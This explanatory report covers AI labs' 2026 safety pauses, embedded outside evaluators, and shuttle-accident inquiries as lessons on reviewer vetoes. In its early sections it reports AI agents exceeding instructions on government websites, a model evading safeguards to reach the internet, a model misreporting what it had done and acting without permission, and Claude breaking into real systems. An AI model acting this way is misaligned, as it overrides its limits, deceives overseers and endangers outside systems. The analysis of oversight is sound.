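On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for government education data, although they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

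The cause of OpenAI's September delay is uncertain. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes it to an internal model that got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Both problems may have contributed. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the company to decide how much confidence is enough. It also expected to have to pause again.

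Three days after the halt, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest 2026 case of a safety finding stopping a release. The company had been aiming for October, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing.

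The model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

The company's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch would cover the first problem, but the news reports don't mention that promise or describe any executive who wanted to go ahead. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the decision came a day before Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference and industry leaders were due to meet President Trump. A new model would have been useful at the conference, though evidence of restraint may have helped the company more at the White House.

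OpenAI also gave up less with this decision than it would have by abandoning a product line. It turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable anyway. Companies can probably accept a reviewer's objection more easily when they already have a better model coming.

Experts who spoke to the Science Media Centre mostly approved of the decision but not of how AI companies make such decisions. Barez said these decisions should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step" and wanted enforceable limits from governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli said the published information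 did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Anthropic's restricted release and training delays

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. In April, Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public for the same reason. gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026), an AI-generated report, says Amodei announced that security specialists would get early, controlled access instead.

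The restriction on models this capable did not last long. On May 28, about seven weeks later, Anthropic said that "swift progress" on safeguards would let it offer models with similar hacking ability to all customers within weeks, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. The delay cost Anthropic some early sales but gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before the same abilities became widely available.

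In August, Anthropic appeared more confident than OpenAI, arguing that developers would not have to pause work on its most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. It later disclosed a pause of its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic halted higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after the security incidents it had disclosed in July. It probably made the August statement during that pause. The statement is consistent with the pause if "pause" means stopping work on a whole model, but a reader in August would not have known that part of the training had stopped.

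Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. This gives teams that want to return to their products a reason to finish this work, much as the 30-minute rule gives researchers a reason to resolve an alert. How well it works depends on who decides whether a team has met the criteria, which Axios doesn't report.

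Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a company's lead over a rival three months behind.

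Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models. Anthropic announced the training delay and the release pause on November 30, eleven days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic could probably afford to wait, but it now also had public shareholders to satisfy.

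Amodei described a higher standard that Anthropic had recently set for itself, not a threshold the model had crossed. In February, when the company dropped its older promise to pause, an executive had said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead" (relayed in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In November Anthropic slowed down alone anyway. Because the delay was voluntary, the executives who chose it can still shorten it.

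Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. The wait could help reviewers because the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only after its 24-hour review, when more staff were using it.

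Anthropic's two-week waiting period has a weaker default than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, under which an activity is supposed to stop if no answer comes in time. After the two weeks, the research can apparently begin even if reviewers still have doubts. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier.

### Joint statements on pacing

During these pauses, the companies began to argue publicly for a slower industry. More than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help pace development. The AI Daily Brief lists coverage of the letter and of its endorsement by OpenAI and Anthropic.

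Within nine hours of one another on September 12, the heads of rival AI companies backed slower AI development. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all expressed support. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The decision removed one source of schedule pressure, at least for a few months.

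David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. The pauses of late September and November partly met that challenge, because neither company was legally required to pause. But both also had political reasons to act, with elections approaching and members of Congress demanding new rules.

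Amodei put a limit on pacing, saying that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, the Chinese projects would move ahead. The delay that leadership will tolerate from a reviewer may therefore depend on an estimate of a rival's progress as well as on the danger found in testing.

On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei wanted the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The voluntary statements leave that decision to the chief executive, but a law like this could stop a chief executive from overriding a reviewer's objection for commercial reasons.

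### Why these pauses don't test a veto

The accounts of these pauses don't describe any reviewer who opposed the chief executive and won.

| Case in 2026 | Who publicly announced or backed it | Known cost | Written basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Amodei | About seven weeks before Anthropic announced a wide release of similar models | The scaling policy did not require it |
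| OpenAI reinforcement learning, from July | Altman | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Judgment going beyond the framework |
| Astra, August | Altman | Delays to development and release | Preparedness Framework, before the formal designation |
| Anthropic's high-risk training environments, summer | The company | Several weeks, plus about 150 engineers reassigned | No known rule |
| OpenAI training, September | The company | No public figure | No known rule |
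| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Jain | The October launch | Fits the 2025 promise on deception |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Amodei | At least six weeks | A new internal standard |

When a chief executive wants to pause, the company pauses whether its reviewers hold a veto or only advise. An outsider can tell which power the reviewers have only when the chief executive wants to launch and a reviewer refuses to approve.

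Most of the 2026 pauses probably resemble the 30% case in the earlier worked example, in which good advice was enough. After its agents had attacked another company and members of Congress had begun demanding action, OpenAI could expect to suffer much of the harm from another failure. None of the pauses is known to have resembled the 10% case, in which a veto would have changed the outcome.

The pauses are still evidence that safety findings can affect decisions. Testers' results on Astra led to restrictions within days, and researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra ended an October launch. Reviewers may also have spent weeks persuading reluctant executives, who then announced the decision as their own. If so, the reviewers would have had real authority without a formal veto. To establish this, an outsider would need the reviewers' recommendation, its date, and a record of what the chief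 executive first wanted to do.

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical pause at Anthropic. The company has a two-month lead, but its safety arguments for a new model fail and its own policy requires a delay. The pause costs it perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, which creates enormous pressure to find an easy fix. The delay goes ahead because the safety researchers "have enough influence", but the scenario assumes they have that influence, and none of the real pauses in 2026 tested it under such pressure.

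## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

During the pauses of 2026, outsiders had to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose about their safety findings. That autumn, both companies let independent researchers examine the evidence more closely. These assessors cannot block a release. Their influence comes from seeing internal evidence and reporting any disagreement to the company's directors or the public.

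OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had given assessors early snapshots of o3 as well as the final launch candidate. But a tester who receives only a model can't see how the company trained it, how staff use it or how well anyone monitors it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

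After that attack, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), what followed in November was much more limited.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, while Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. The account below of what each agreement covers relies mainly on OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

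| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
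| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI provides model snapshots, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will be able to use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, read the reasoning that models write before they answer, and study transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

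Access to staff is the most disputed term. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

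Suppose the tester who found the hospital flaw works at OpenAI, isn't on the list and writes to Apollo. OpenAI will learn of the contact before Apollo hears the details. Apollo can publish what the tester said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. These rules keep rumours out of the reports, but they give a reviewer who fears retaliation little reason to use the channel. OpenAI has told critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

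Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on site and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It also has protocols for conflict disclosures and for cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that the hope of a job doesn't soften a report. Conflicts can also involve whole organisations. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

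If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that fails, it can approach the committee directly. This procedure covers the conditions of Transluce's work and doesn't mention disputes over whether to launch a model. More usefully, the committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so it won't depend on leadership for information about what Transluce assessed.

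### Who controls publication

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Some earlier terms were stricter. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

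One restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which largely prevents its findings from influencing a release through public pressure. If Transluce discovers that an unreleased model deceives its users, it can tell the committee, but customers and legislators won't learn of the finding from Transluce while the model is still waiting for approval.

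### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has a longer record at Anthropic, and its early reviews led to changes in documents. METR (2026) reviewed a February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and again expected a corrected public version.

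METR then examined two sections of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20 and was based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic held the only veto in this arrangement, the power to stop publication of the review. It made no redactions, and METR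 did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its second investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29, without payment. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

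METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. When it included other developers' models in the analysis, its estimate fell to 1.4 times.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert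 might have read it differently.

Doubling the pace of progress is one of the thresholds for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the August report. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

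METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

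Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. At the end of November it announced the delay to pretraining. METR may have influenced both decisions, but the order of events doesn't establish that it did. No public evidence shows that METR's reviews changed a decision to release a model.

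### When the review arrives

Under its policy, Anthropic sends a risk report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board receives the report. By then, the company's leaders have already approved the report and any release plans that depend on it. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's, and may require this later.

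A full outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's judgment about whether a model is highly capable therefore helps determine whether outsiders must check its work. If the November declaration applies to models in the next report, heavy redactions would make an outside review mandatory. The Trust can also request a review.

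METR's second review of the August report appeared about 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models it assessed. By then, Anthropic had published test results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cleared Astra for release in less than four weeks. A 16-week review would come too late to inform a decision made that quickly, though it can improve the next one.

METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version, so their findings couldn't have delayed that release. Apollo complains that outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before launch.

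One remedy is to separate assessments from launches, so that launch dates don't shorten them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined several companies' most capable internal models in an exercise that METR designed to repeat periodically. This approach also lets assessors examine models before their public release, but their conclusions may not be ready when an executive has to decide whether to launch.

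Companies may also want time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this. The delay makes sense for the hospital flaw, since an early report could help attackers. But if OpenAI launched on Friday and took two weeks to fix the flaw, the public would learn of the objection only after customers had been using the model.

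### Can publication replace a veto?

Publishing a reviewer's objection can make it costly to ignore. In the earlier worked example, the executive releases the model with a 10% risk because this saves the company 10. If release would lead to a published objection that cost the company more than 10 in lost customers or legal trouble, the executive would hold the model.

The objection needs to be more damaging if the executive doubts that it will be published. With a 50% chance of publication, the damage would have to exceed 20. If a rival's launch raised the cost of delay to 60, the damage would have to exceed 50 even if publication were certain. An executive is therefore more likely to disregard publication under schedule pressure, as she is with advice. A veto still works when delay becomes expensive, as long as the company respects it.

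The best evidence that outside scrutiny changes a company's behaviour comes from preparation for a review. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found relevant transcripts the search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The discovery didn't depend on METR publishing anything, but it came seven months after the incident.

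Assessors also depend on the companies they criticise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the second. For mandatory reviews, Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in the company and aims to avoid teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI developers. METR's October review shows that a dependent assessor can still criticise a company, but outsiders can't see what an assessor left out.

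Confidentiality causes a different problem, because people outside the company have to trust the assessor's summary. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A subpoena could override redactions that METR had to accept. In that case, the published summary would have been useful mainly because legislators learned from it what to ask for.

The assessors have no power to delay a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on real decisions. Anthropic's policy does not require the company to hold a release during an outside review, and Transluce's published terms give it no right to request a delay. Transluce's best chance of stopping a dangerous OpenAI model is probably to persuade the Safety and Security Committee in private,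 since the board can reverse leadership's decision before the public knows that the model exists.

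## Inquiries into spaceflight and aviation accidents

Assessors inside AI companies see only the evidence the companies agree to share. Official inquiries into fatal accidents usually get much more, and some of the fullest records concern two American space shuttles and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather and then withdrew the recommendation. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs that evening almost hour by hour from the participants' testimony.

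Every shuttle launch needed approval at four levels. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, then project managers at NASA's centres, the shuttle programme manager and the head of space flight reviewed it in turn. Challenger had passed all four levels by January 15. On January 27 a NASA manager asked Thiokol whether the cold forecast for the next morning was a concern, and Thiokol's engineers in Utah thought it was. On the flight with the coldest O-rings until then, at 53°F, gas had blown past a ring and left jet-black grease behind it. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time.

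At 8:45 p.m. the engineers joined a conference call with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's project manager for the boosters, argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint. With a limit of 53°F, he said, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

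Kilminster asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with a sketch and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the new recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

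Hardy's remark had given Thiokol something close to a veto. Its managers could probably have stopped the launch by repeating their earlier answer, but the engineers who understood the joint best had no such power. NASA asked for Thiokol's signature, but the manager who signed worked for a company that depended on NASA's business.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". But Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to his own thinking, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

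### Having to prove that the launch was unsafe

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund told the commission that on this night "the roles kind of switched". His team tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. He realised only days later that the company had abandoned its usual position.

The engineers had little evidence. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no numbers. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back into shape. Someone else pointed out that gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight had been much worse, but he was comparing only two flights.

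Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that no amount of data could have proved that all the seals would fail, because all but one of the booster joints held the next morning. Engineers can rarely prove in advance that a machine will fail when it is about to operate outside the range of past experience. On the conference call, this uncertainty counted in favor of launching, though under a default like OpenAI's 30-minute rule it would have been a reason to wait.

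Boisjoly, who didn't claim a right to stop the launch, told the commission that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, and that he had done all he could.

### Why the objection went no higher

Escalation failed as well. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, testified that he decided not to take the problem to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. His own deputy had suggested warning Aldrich hours earlier. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich, but they talked about rough seas that might delay the ships sent to recover the boosters. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his own level.

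At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas didn't pass this on to Aldrich, because Aldrich was outside his reporting line. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, later told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

NASA already had a formal way to stop a launch for a problem this serious. After severe O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the following flights, a label for safety problems that could justify not launching. He then waived the constraint six times in a row, and nobody told Aldrich or his superior that it existed. Mulloy could both impose and lift the constraint, and he was also responsible for getting the boosters ready on time.

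NASA's safety staff played no part in the decision to launch Challenger. Nobody had thought to invite any of them to the conference call before the launch, and the Rogers Commission heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned them. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality reported to the head of the department that developed the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer was in charge of safety for the whole agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

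A stronger safety office would have had a trend in O-ring damage to report. O-rings in this type of joint had been damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the later flights. Nobody had assembled the data, and Marshall's quality director admitted afterwards that the pattern "jumps off the page" once somebody does. The programme manager's office was also unlikely to spot it, because in 1983 NASA had shortened the list of problems that projects had to report to that office, at the request of the safety director at another NASA centre.

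NASA was also trying to fly much more often than it could manage. It had projected 24 flights a year by 1990 and scheduled 15 for 1986, although the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained its staff. The Rogers Commission found that commitments to customers may at times have obscured engineering concerns. Crews later in 1986 would have had so little simulator time that, according to the astronaut Henry Hartsfield, somebody would have had to stand up "for the first time" and demand a delay.

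### Vaughan's rival reading

The commission's account suggests that managers under pressure ignored a warning and hid it from their superiors. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, says the commission found a failure to prevent a predictable accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same view. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and she told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that NASA looked like a typical one until she read the documents in the National Archives.

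In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues that the Challenger launch was a mistake made by people who followed the rules. She traces it to what she calls the normalisation of deviance. The booster team had predicted no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, the engineers treated it as a new risk, studied it, found a local cause, fixed that and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Several flights would then return with no O-ring damage, and the next case would look like a separate problem. The team used each decision as the baseline for the next, and so came to accept more and more damage without ever making a choice that seemed reckless.

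The Rogers Commission saw the same pattern but judged it more harshly. It reported that in 1977 a Marshall engineer called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint's design unchanged, and that two more protest memos followed in 1978 and 1979. It found no reply to either. As flights confirmed the damage, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

Vaughan also interprets the conference call differently. Thiokol's engineers had set themselves a deadline because costly launch preparations would begin at midnight. They divided up the charts and sent them off without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument. The engineers' case was weak by the usual standards of a launch review, so the managers attacked it, more harshly than usual. Thiokol muted its telephone during the break, so NASA's staff didn't know the engineers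 still objected, and the engineers didn't know NASA's staff expected the launch to be called off. All but one of the engineers left the call expecting more damage but no catastrophe.

| Question | Rogers Commission | Vaughan |
|---|---|---|
| Did managers break the rules? | Marshall failed to report launch constraints as required | Managers followed NASA's procedures |
| Why did earlier damage not stop the flights? | Managers played down a known design fault | Engineers and managers together came to see the damage as normal |
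| Why did Thiokol reverse itself? | To please its customer | Its engineers' case failed the usual tests of evidence |
| What should change? | Safety staff need more independence and better information | Penalties are not enough, because habits and working conditions shape what people see as reasonable |

The two accounts contradict each other on whether managers broke the rules. The commission cites a specific document that required projects to report launch constraints, but it also found that NASA's reporting requirements were spread across many documents, with little agreement about which applied. Mulloy could have believed he was complying, so the missed report is weak evidence of deliberate concealment.

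How much a veto would have helped depends on which account is right. If managers knowingly suppressed a warning, a veto for the engineers would have prevented the disaster. On Vaughan's account, it would have helped only on the night before the launch, because the same engineers had supported the earlier flights. Boisjoly was comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. Similarly, an AI tester who accepts a slightly higher failure rate with each new model could hold a veto for years and never see a reason to use it.

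### Columbia and the missing images

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the damage and destroyed the shuttle, again killing seven people. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem, much as it had treated the O-ring damage as an acceptable risk.

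The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a programme under heavy schedule pressure. NASA had promised Congress that it would launch a key section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004. Employees told investigators that they felt pressure to meet that date, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. When a large piece of foam came off during a launch in October 2002, managers asked for an analysis but let its due date move to after Columbia's flight.

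While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of the strike tried three times to get pictures of the wing, which the Defense Department might have been able to take. They made the requests through different managers instead of the official channel. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for the images, but she did not reach the engineers who were assessing the damage. She found no requirement, and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department.

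The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the images they needed to assess it. According to the board, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had 17 years earlier. They never obtained the evidence they needed to recommend abandoning the mission, so there was no such recommendation to overrule. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

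NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this did not reflect reality, and that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. These staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. Even when every employee has the authority to stop work, it is difficult to use if the people trained to judge the danger depend on the programme they would be stopping.

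The board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's reactor programme. In a passage quoted in *A Silent Safety Program*, it described Navy programme leaders who encourage bad news and, if nobody disagrees, take responsibility for examining the question more thoroughly. At NASA, people had difficulty getting dissenting opinions up through the hierarchy.

### The independent technical authority

The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would have complete control over specifications, requirements and any waivers to them. One board member, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The board wanted headquarters to pay for the authority directly and to give it no responsibility for cost or schedule.

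The proposal gave the authority more than a veto on launch day. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse trends across flights, own the hazard reports and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Such a body could have refused each of Mulloy's six waivers, or ruled that the foam strike of October 2002 needed an explanation before the next flight. The arrangement also addresses Vaughan's concern, because people who haven't approved the earlier exceptions might notice how far the standard has moved, although after a few years they could also get used to the damage.

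NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority. He delegated the work to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, who each took charge of a system or discipline. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, replaced this short-lived arrangement with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which worked largely through the directors of NASA's centres.

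Their funding stayed separate from the programmes, and dissenters could appeal as far as the administrator. But NASA's 2007 management rules also let a programme manager proceed "at risk" during an appeal. The arrangement brought the authority closer to the engineers doing the work, but its default was weaker than the board had wanted.

A dispute in June 2006 shows how the new system worked. Before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still break off one part of the tank. Griffin overrode them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The two officials kept their objections on the record but didn't appeal, because they thought the danger was mainly to the shuttle. It launched on July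 4 and returned safely.

Unlike in 1986, the administrator knew about the objections, and he gave his reasons before the launch. The reviewers kept their jobs. However, their formal "no-go" was still in effect only advice, because the administrator could overrule it. The safe landing does not prove that his decision was right.

### Boeing's delegated reviewers

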